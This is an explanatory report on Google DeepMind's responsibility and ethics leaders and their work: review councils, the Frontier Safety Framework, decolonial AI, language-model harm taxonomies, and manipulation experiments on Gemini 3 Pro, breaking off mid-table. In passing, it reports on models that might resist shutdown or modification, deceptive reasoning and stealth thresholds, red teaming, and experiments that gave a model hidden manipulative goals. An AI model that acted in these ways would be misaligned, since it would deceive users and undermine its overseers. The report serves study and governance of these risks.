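# The people who lead responsibility and ethics research at Google DeepMind, and their work

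## Who the six are, and how Google DeepMind reviews its own systems

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It began in London in 2010 as an independent company called DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain group in 2023. The laboratory builds Gemini, a family of language models. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and they are the basis of today's chatbots. The company also employs people to study how its systems may affect users and society, and to decide how to respond. Helen King, Dawn Bloxwich, William Isaac, Iason Gabriel, Laura Weidinger and Shakir Mohamed have led or shaped much of that work. King and Bloxwich have worked mainly on internal review and governance, while the other four are known for their research.

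Much of that research is sociotechnical, meaning it studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. A sociotechnical study of a hiring tool, for instance, would look at the recruiters and applicants as well as the software.

### The six people

In February 2026, King signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) as Vice President, Responsibility, at Google DeepMind. The report summarised the company's work of the previous year. King also co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, the laboratory's internal review group, with Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer.

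Bloxwich was director of a team called Pioneering Responsibly in November 2023, according to Google DeepMind's *Putting ethics into practice* (2023), a short film about the company's staff. The film's description presents the job as getting colleagues to think about the unintended consequences of their work at every stage. Bloxwich's limited public record consists mainly of that film and a jointly written account of one release review, and neither offers a personal view of AI risk distinguishable from the company's.

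Isaac, a political scientist by training, co-wrote the 2020 paper on decolonial AI with Mohamed and Marie-Therese Png. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a wider agreement with the British government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute had been testing the company's models since November 2023. The agreement added joint research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and on AI's social, emotional and labour-market effects.

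Gabriel is a philosopher whose best-known work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to the intentions or values it is meant to serve. Gabriel also led a long 2024 report on AI assistants, meaning AI agents that plan and carry out actions for a user who instructs them in ordinary language.

Weidinger led the 2021 taxonomy of harms from language models and has since worked on safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system can cause harm, and if so, how and how badly. Her personal website named no employer in 2026, but a March 2026 paper lists her at Google DeepMind.

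Mohamed researches machine learning and co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, an African organisation for teaching and research in the field. He was first author on the decolonial paper, his best-known work on the social side of AI.

### What happens before a release

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (October 2023) is the fullest public description of how the company reviews a model from proposal to release. The company wrote it after the British government asked for an account of its safety practices ahead of an international summit.

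The process starts with a staff group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which works with researchers who propose to build or update a model to determine whether it could pose ethical or safety risks. If it could, the team and the researchers complete a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment. It describes the model's specific risks and benefits, how they might come about, and what the developers intend to do about them. The two groups update the assessment at several stages of development, and for many assessments they draw on dedicated research or outside experts.

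Leading models also go through safety evaluations. In 2023, the evaluations in use for language models covered content safety, and fairness and inclusion. The company was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities: help with biological weapons, persuasion and manipulation, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help.

The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders from across the laboratory, then considers the assessment and the test results. It recommends whether a model should go ahead to further development or deployment, and it can attach conditions. Meanwhile, the model's developers put technical and policy safeguards in place. The company credits the council with prompting some of these safeguards, including SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated material.

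The 2023 account describes the council as making recommendations and does not mention a veto. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) assigns the final decision on model releases to a different body, the Launch Review forum. Its passage on governance forums does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council or explain how the council's recommendations reach the people who approve a launch. The council was still active in December 2025, when Isaac and Larter described it as monitoring emerging risks, reviewing assessments and putting safeguards in place. It is hard to tell from the public documents what happens if the two bodies disagree.

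Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads another group, the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, Legg's council deals with extreme risks from powerful future systems, while the council that King and Ibrahim chair reviews the laboratory's current research, projects and collaborations. The two councils work closely together.

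| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King co-chair; senior leaders rotate | Reviews current work against Google's AI Principles and recommends whether, and on what terms, to proceed |
| AGI Safety Council | Legg leads | Works on safeguards against extreme risks from future AGI |
| Launch Review forum | Google's 2026 account names no members | Approves model releases |
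| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

The technical safety teams do research and engineering on the models themselves, for example on alignment or on robustness, which is a system's ability to behave reliably under unusual or hostile conditions. Reviewers use their findings, but the teams are not a review body.

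### The standard the council applies

The council measures projects against Google's AI Principles, the company's published standards for its AI work. The original 2018 version set seven objectives for AI applications, including that they be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, and be tested for safety. It also listed four kinds of work that Google would not do: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

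In February 2025 Google removed the second part. The revised principles fall under three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and commit the company to human oversight, due diligence, and work whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. They retain international law and human rights as standards to align with. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika of Google defended the change by pointing to global competition over AI, and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the 2026 *Progress Report*, Google explains the revision more blandly, as reflecting its latest understanding of opportunities and risks.

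The 2018 text ruled out weapons, so reviewers did not have to estimate the benefits of a weapon proposal. It let them weigh benefits against risks only in its first category, overall harm. The revision extended that weighing to weapons and surveillance. A council that works from the new text can still advise against such a project, but its members have to make the case that the risks outweigh the benefits.

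### AlphaFold as a worked example

The company has described one review at length, that of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) explain how DeepMind decided to share the system. Bloxwich is one of the five authors.

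The reviewing body then was the Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks and included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security specialists and policy staff. It may well be the present council under an earlier name, since the company said in 2023 that the council had been meeting for more than five years, but neither account links the two. The committee worked from DeepMind's own Operating Principles, which included the same four refusals as Google's 2018 list.

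The questions began in 2020, as the team prepared for CASP, a biennial contest in which entrants predict protein structures that experiments have only just revealed. DeepMind's staff lacked expertise in many of the relevant areas, so they consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. The most serious worry was that someone might use AlphaFold, by accident or on purpose, to do harm with proteins. The experts persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained, though they thought future advances would need a new assessment. Many argued strongly for free and wide access.

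The consultation changed the plan for predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence. DeepMind had considered leaving them out, but experimental biologists wanted them kept, with a clear and well-calibrated measure of confidence for each part of a structure, so that scientists could judge when to trust a prediction and when to use another method. The experts also warned that the release could widen gaps within science, and urged direct help for underfunded fields such as neglected tropical diseases.

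The committee endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code, and built a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. It first covered every protein in the human body, and by September 2022 it held over 200 million structures, with labels for high and low confidence. The company also formed partnerships with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse as of September 2022.

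This is good evidence that the review could alter a release, and the change to the low-confidence predictions is specific enough to be convincing. But it is the company's own account of a project that went well, and the experts' advice favoured publication, which the scientists presumably wanted too. It doesn't show how much influence the committee would have had over a product team with a launch date.

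### Thresholds for the most capable models

By 2023 the company thought that more powerful systems would need more than ordinary review. In its response to the British government, it outlined a scheme in which staff would assign each model a risk category before training, watch for unexpected jumps in performance during training, and apply safeguards to match the category. Anyone who wanted to relax those safeguards would have to take the request to an expert committee.

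In May 2024, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a protocol for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework depends on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. King helped present the third version in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes two main additions.

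The first is a threshold for harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, whereas legitimate persuasion gives reasons. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that flatters one lonely user into a bad decision would fall well short of the threshold, so the company has to deal with such cases by other means, including the manipulation experiments that Weidinger and others have worked on.

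The other addition concerns misalignment, particularly models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The previous version took only an exploratory approach, with warning levels for deceptive reasoning. The 2025 text adds protocols for models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. Such a model is dangerous if misused, and it might also act in ways nobody directed while the company is using it to build further models.

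When a model reaches a relevant threshold, the company conducts a safety case review before external launch. This is a detailed analysis meant to show that staff have reduced the risks to a manageable level. The 2025 version extends this review to large-scale internal use for the advanced AI-research thresholds. That seems right, since a system that automates research could do serious damage before any customer has access to it.

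Version 3.1, from April 2026, added two Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and act without detection.

Judging by these texts, King thinks a company should match its precautions to the severity of the risk, set thresholds in advance, and revise them as evidence comes in. In the 2026 summary, Richardson and King say responsibility also means giving people broad access to useful tools, and they cite work to prevent blindness and flood forecasts that reach 700 million people. Because King co-signed all of these texts with other executives, they show what King will defend in public but not what King argued for in private, including any arguments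 King lost.

### Two criticisms

The sharpest objection to the framework is that it leaves unclear who makes the decisions. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new thresholds and stronger security measures in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), but found the new section on governance thin. The section refers to responsibilities and escalation procedures without identifying who is responsible for which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outside parties may take part "as needed", and the company decides when they are needed. By contrast, its competitor Anthropic has committed to outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

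The reviewer also thought some of the new thresholds were vague. The two levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", with no explanation of how to tell them apart.

Google had partly answered the GovAI criticism two months before version 3.1 appeared. According to the *Progress Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3, and the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it. Google presents this as outside validation of its internal work, and it means the company is no longer the only source of evidence about its models. But evaluators have no say in what happens after they report a problem, and the criticism was chiefly about that.

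The second criticism is about timing. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card, the standard summary of a model's properties and tests, in mid-April and more detail at the end of that month. Google initially explained the delay by calling the March version experimental. In August 2025, some sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, some by outside testers.

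The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Google's reply was about whether it had tested the model, while the critics objected that people were using the model before anyone outside the company could read the results. The critics had the better case on that point, because labelling a model experimental does not reduce its users' exposure to risk. Google did better with Gemini 3, publishing at launch an account of how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds. Flynn and colleagues promise safety case reviews before "external launches", but their post does not specify whether an experimental release counts as one.

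### The changes of August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced on 5 August that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and answers to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu is the first-named author of the AlphaFold account, which defends ethical review in detail.

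Staff in London asked whether power was moving to Google's headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *how stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees thought the unit was losing more of its independence.

The reshuffle seems not to have affected the council. In November 2026, Google DeepMind still listed Ibrahim and King as the council's co-chairs and Legg as head of the AGI Safety Council, in the same words as in March. This is weak evidence because company web pages are often out of date, but there is no sign that King or the others lost their posts.

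A second move, which became public later that month, may matter more. Google planned to transfer a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a team that tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared for the independence of their research and their access to the people who build Gemini. Some asked to join research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen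 "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google had argued the opposite in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The staff who objected in 2026 were in effect repeating that argument.

Both reports were written in the days before the change was due to take effect, and they describe only a plan. Blueprint's account does not name any of the six or make clear whether the 90 include the Responsible Development and Innovation team, whose assessments the council relies on. If they do, King's council could keep its chairs and remit while the people who prepare its cases work in another part of Google, further from the developers whose models they assess.

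## Decolonial AI: the 2020 paper by Mohamed, Png and Isaac

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac argued that AI researchers tend to miss harms to people with little say over the technology, and that the history of colonialism is a good guide to where those harms will fall. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind at the time, and Png was a doctoral student at Oxford. The paper drew a lot of attention for a work of theory, ranking 87th in the tracking company Altmetric's list of the most discussed research of 2020, according to RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021).

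### Values, and who bears the risk

"Decolonial AI" starts by distinguishing two kinds of values that guide scientific work. Epistemic values, such as internal consistency, help scientists judge whether a claim is true. Contextual values, which are moral and social, affect which projects people take up and what they do with the results. Engineers make choices based on contextual values all the time, often without noticing.

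Mohamed, Png and Isaac give the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for an extra-care programme. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it turned away Black patients at a higher rate than white patients. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, but the American system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients looked healthier than they were. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the health systems wanted to save money and cost was convenient to predict.

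Mohamed's position on AI risk follows from cases like this. He and his co-authors read the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, as focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both issues critical but object that the guidelines ignored who would be hurt first, which in matters of peace and security means people in conflict zones in developing countries. On technical safety, they describe the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it does, and then ask who got to decide what it should do. The health algorithm could pass a narrow safety test, since it predicted costs as intended. They therefore want researchers to study "social safety" alongside technical safety. They don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and their argument doesn't depend on such an estimate.

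Mohamed gave a more everyday example in the TIME article *Shakir Mohamed*. In 1998, scientists used new methods to forecast the El Niño weather system in Peru, but the fishing industry often misread or ignored the forecasts, partly because the scientists didn't know how to talk to fishermen.

### What coloniality adds to talk of bias

Coloniality means the patterns of power and value that began under colonial rule and outlast it. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano traced them through political authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Calling a system biased usually means that its data or model has a fault, which an engineer might correct. Looking for coloniality also involves asking why the data came out that way, who profits, and why similar things happen to similar groups in different countries. Mohamed, Png and Isaac think developers can use the history of these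 patterns to foresee who is likely to suffer from a new technology, before anyone has measured the damage.

But nearly all of their cases were already known by 2020. The cases show that the theory can be used to organise known harms, which is easier than predicting new ones.

The word "decolonial" is contentious. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in a 2012 essay, *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life, and that the word loses its meaning when people apply it to other reforms. Mohamed and colleagues partly answer this objection by separating territorial decolonisation from structural decolonisation, which means undoing colonial habits in economics, language and thought. They say their paper is about the structural kind.

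That definition is clear, but a company could adopt its vocabulary without changing what it does. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, takes up the South African scholar Rachel Adams's worry that firms could mention race and historical power in their ethics work while continuing to extract resources as before. Mollema thinks decolonising AI has little value unless it is revolutionary. Tacheva, Appedu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Abolition as Decolonial Rupture in AI Empire*, argue for "AI abolition", a continuing practice of refusal, rather than surface-level mitigation. Mohamed and colleagues are reformers by comparison, and think AI could even help to undo colonial patterns, for instance by exposing unequal treatment in medicine.

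### Three forms of harm

Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one group and the privileging of another. The paper's examples include predictive policing in the United States and New Delhi, and hate-speech filters that mark Black vernacular as toxic. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the framework to speech-to-text software. Colonial governments ruled partly through language, and software that favours colonial languages over Indigenous ones can continue that rule in digital form.

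Algorithmic exploitation means that the institutions and industries around AI take unfair advantage of people, often those who are already marginalised. One example is data labelling, or tagging images or text so that a model can learn from them. Many labellers live in former colonies and work for very low pay with little protection. Mohamed, Png and Isaac call this a complicated case, because the work also brings income and flexibility. De Vries makes a similar point in the University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), writing that Kenyan data workers need proper protection and stable jobs but often have few alternatives.

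The other example of exploitation is beta-testing, in which developers try out early software on real users. Some organisations do this abroad because the law there is weaker, a practice known as ethics dumping. The paper's main case is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that it tested tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections, partly because data protection was weak there, and meant to use them later in America and Britain. Nigeria fits this account better than Kenya, whose 2017 vote came after the American election of 2016.

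Algorithmic dispossession describes policies that concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and take them from everyone else. The paper's example is international rule-making. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not think it reflected their interests. Mohamed, Png and Isaac also warned that countries might copy AI guidelines that did not suit them.

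In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) argues that this is now happening, and that African governments have turned outside models into national and regional frameworks with little adaptation to local legal traditions. This is the best support for the claim that the 2020 paper showed foresight, though Effoduh uses the same theory and so does not test it independently.

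### Predictive policing in Oakland

Isaac had studied algorithmic oppression in detail before the 2020 paper gave it that name. In *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), he and the statistician Kristian Lum examined an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of crime-prediction software. The algorithm, adapted from earthquake models, divides a city into a grid and uses the type, place and time of past crimes to forecast the next day's crime in each square. Police then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest forecasts. The algorithm uses no data on race. The Markup (2021) reported the company's claim that this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

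The input was the Oakland police department's record of drug crimes. To check it against an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

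Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it picked each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

In that run, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not affect how many crimes the police recorded. In another, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the new total into later forecasts. A square with ten recorded crimes would enter the data with twelve, while an unpatrolled square with as much drug use would gain nothing. As the simulated year went on, the algorithm predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the squares it was already targeting.

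As The Markup noted, the study did not use forecasts that any police force had acted on, and the 20% is an assumption. The study shows that the loop can happen, but not how strong it is in a real city. Another doubt was about the survey estimates, which place drug crimes where users live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), a reply from the human rights group behind the study, points out that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, and that selling is less likely than possession to happen near home. It adds that the loop would distort even a perfectly representative set of records. That answers the doubt about the loop, but the contrast between targeting and drug use still depends on the estimates.

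None of this required a theory of colonialism, but Png argues for adding one in Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*, because nobody can put the effect of predictive policing on African Americans in context without the history of slavery. That history helps explain why the police records looked as they did, and it also affects the remedy. A statistician might correct the records and keep the software, whereas Mohamed and colleagues want the people such systems target to be able to contest them and have them withdrawn.

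### Three tactics, and the trouble with using them

The first tactic is critical technical practice, an idea from the AI researcher Philip Agre. In this practice, developers question the assumptions and power relations in their work as they do it, instead of leaving ethics to a separate assessment.

*Decolonial AI* then discusses "reverse tutelage", in which powerful groups learn from less powerful ones as well as teaching them. Its clearest example is a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Affected users exposed the tool's limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

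The last tactic is to renew political communities, so that developers move from benevolence towards solidarity and the people affected by AI can shape, own or reject it.

Practitioners have found this hard to apply. Woodgate (2024), in *Decolonial AI*, summarises a discussion among data scientists and academics who liked the ideas but found some of the language dense. They had little time for such reflection and little power to act on it, and observed that product managers are sometimes in charge of a single button. They concluded that some regulation from above was necessary. Mohamed and colleagues had already acknowledged that their tactics do not add up to a conclusive method, and the tactics give a release reviewer nothing to check.

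Other researchers have since produced more specific procedures. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) uses decolonial computing to audit whether online platforms favour colonial content, with community input on the audit's design. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which cites the 2020 paper, describes work with educators in Hawai'i to design tools for auditing AI.

It is also hard to decide who should do the teaching in reverse tutelage. Mollema fears repeating an old story in which a generous North allows the South to take part. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of AI image generators, raises a harder problem. Caste is older than colonialism, so people can present upper-caste ideas as authentic local knowledge and call the result decolonial. The researchers found Hindu deities in the background of many images whose prompts had nothing to do with religion. They recommend combining decolonial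 approaches with anti-caste ones. They were responding to other work by Png, but their point also applies to the 2020 paper. It warns against crude oppositions between North and South and against speaking for the oppressed, but it doesn't explain how a developer should choose between local people who disagree.

### The Indaba, and participation that isn't token

Since 2017, when the Deep Learning Indaba began, Mohamed had been building the kind of community the paper recommends. Its annual meeting connects African researchers with mentors and one another. Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) lists 988 people at the 2025 meeting in Rwanda and 390 travel grants. It also notes that the organisation had not yet gathered systematic evidence of its long-term effects on careers and institutions. More tangible evidence comes from groups that began as workshops at the Indaba,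 such as Masakhane, which works on software for African languages.

*Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI by Birhane, Isaac, Gabriel, Mohamed and colleagues, also uses Masakhane as a case study. More than 400 people joined Masakhane's online community, which had no entry requirements or fixed roles, and built benchmarks for translation from English into 39 African languages. The paper praises this work but points out that companies could profit from the results while the speakers gained little. Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, guarded against this by refusing to share the data with corporations.

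The third case is the Data Card Playbook, a Google method for documenting datasets with input from several groups. Participants are given fixed tasks and have almost no room to question what the AI system is for. The authors add that good documentation would not stop someone from using the data in a system that targets refugees.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people superficially or uses their voices to support a decision it has already made. There is a colonial precedent in 1920s Africa, where British administrators ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement.

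The same suspicion could fall on Mohamed, Png and Isaac. Mohamed and Isaac were DeepMind employees in 2020, and Png had been an intern there, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*. Their paper describes technology corporations as "metropoles", today's imperial centres, but it singles out Cambridge Analytica and Palantir for harmful testing, not Google. A disclaimer presents the opinions as personal. The acknowledgements thank Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory day to day, so the work was not kept secret from DeepMind.

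The Indaba has similar ties. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* lists Mohamed as a trustee and other Google staff in charge of sponsorship and awards. It also lists a workshop on building AI agents in Africa without depending on frontier models, which Google sells. Google's money and staff evidently haven't kept that subject off the programme.

The 2022 paper comes closest to answering the charge. Most of its authors were at Google or DeepMind, yet it criticises a Google method by name and says that participation organised by private actors cannot replace democratic politics. By that standard, even a very good consultation by Google DeepMind would not entitle the company to decide matters that belong to voters and their governments.

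## The 2021 list of language-model harms, and the tests that followed

The decolonial paper urged developers to foresee harm but gave them little to check their systems against. The following year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. Isaac and Gabriel were among the 23 DeepMind researchers who wrote it. The group worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models a mass-market product, so they often had to guess how people would use the models.

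### How the list came about

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version, describes the method. DeepMind researchers from several disciplines held workshops to think of harms that language models had caused or might cause. They then searched research in fields from computer science to gender studies, as well as news articles and civil society reports, for anything they had missed.

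The workshops were for DeepMind's own researchers. Both versions recommend involving affected communities but leave most of that for later, which doesn't fit well with the "reverse tutelage" that Isaac had recommended in 2020. The authors also left out harms that occur while a company is training a model, including harms to the low-paid data labellers whom the decolonial paper had discussed under the heading of exploitation.

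The table shows the six areas as they stood in 2022, with one way harm can arise in each. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were early OpenAI models.

| Area | One way harm arises | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | A model mirrors the prejudices in its training text. GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases | Stereotypes, hate speech, exclusionary norms, worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
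| Information hazards | A model memorises private details and repeats them. GPT-2 gave out phone numbers without any malicious prompting | Leaks of sensitive information | Correct guesses about a person's private traits |
| Misinformation | A model learns which sentences are likely, which is different from learning which are true | False information, and material harm from bad advice | None |
| Malicious uses | A model writes hundreds of versions of a false story, and a propagandist picks the best | Cheaper disinformation | Malicious code, fraud and targeted manipulation, surveillance and censorship |
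| Human-computer interaction | Fluent conversation leads users to credit a chatbot with empathy it lacks | Gender and ethnic stereotypes in a chatbot's persona | Overreliance, loss of privacy through misplaced trust, manipulation |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Developers build products for the languages a model handles well, so other speakers gain less | Environmental costs of running models | Inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative work, unequal access |

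A language model may produce misinformation even if it was trained only on true sentences. Given "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may still rate "Leila owns a cat" as likely. Weidinger and colleagues added that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it.

A risk counted as observed if there was evidence of it in language models, and as anticipated if it was expected from experience with other technologies. The 2022 version has headings for ten observed and ten anticipated risks, although it gives the total as 21. The labels evidently depended on judgements about how much evidence was enough, since two risks changed labels between versions. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, and unequal access moved the other way.

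Several of the anticipated harms have since occurred. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could often infer people's location, income and sex from their Reddit posts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Google DeepMind researchers have measured manipulation in experiments. This is a good record, though broad categories are easier to get right than specific predictions. The technical claims became outdated sooner. In 2021 the authors cited evidence that larger models were worse at avoiding false claims, but by 2022 they reported that larger models did better on factual questions overall.

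### Testing the model, its users and society

A company can't learn from a list whether its own model causes any of these harms. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find out, borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers once tested each part of a system separately and added up the results. This suited hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it fails when people and software interact freely, because the combination can cause an accident even if every part works. The paper therefore divides evaluation into three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on society. Its worked example is misinformation, but the method applies just as well to harmful manipulation.

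At the capability layer, testers examine the model by itself. They might count how often its replies appeal to users' fear or guilt. This takes fairly few resources, and developers can repeat it while building the model.

Tests of human interaction examine whether people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model. The effect depends on who they are and what they are using the model for. For example, a frightening message about vitamins may have no effect on a pharmacist but may lead an anxious patient to buy some.

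The last layer covers effects on elections, markets or public trust, some of which are too small to notice in any one person. If a chatbot changed the vote of one user in 200, an experiment with a few hundred people would probably miss the effect, but it would change 50,000 votes among ten million users. To detect it, researchers would need evidence from outside the laboratory, such as surveys before and after many people began using the chatbot.

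Researchers can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence. A good result at one layer doesn't make up for a missing test at another.

### What existing tests missed

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023. They found few or no tests for several kinds of harm. Most tests examined the model alone, and few examined users or society. Three-quarters of the tests assessed only text, and they found four tests for audio and none for video.

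The survey included 83 tests of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but they left large gaps. Sixty covered only text, and 17% dealt with links between occupations and just two genders. Tests for religion, age, disability or social class were much rarer.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a more systematic search and more than 200 tests, and found the same three gaps. They searched only English-language publications, so they may have missed work done elsewhere. Harms to human autonomy, which include manipulation, were among the least tested, and few researchers had tested any harm by observing real users.

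In 2024, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues developed STAR, a method for red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its faults. STAR gives each tester generated instructions about what kind of harm to try to provoke and which group to target, so that the testers don't all try the same few attacks. When raters disagree about the results, an extra arbitration step takes their differing views into account instead of treating the disagreement as noise.

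### The manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro at the first two layers. Its last two authors are Weidinger and Kristian Lum, who wrote the Oakland policing study with Isaac. The team ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India).

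Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat. For half of the chat group, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue that goal ("explicit steering"). For the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts ("non-explicit steering").

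Participants then marked their view again. Those who had started out neutral or on the model's side could strengthen their belief, while those who had started on the other side could flip, by crossing the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also tested whether people would act:

- In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaigning organisation.
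- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues measured each effect by comparing the odds of a change in the chat groups with the odds among card readers. The table shows which differences were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance. With so many participants, even a small difference can be significant.

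| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both chat groups above cards | Both above cards, and explicit above non-explicit | Non-explicit below cards |
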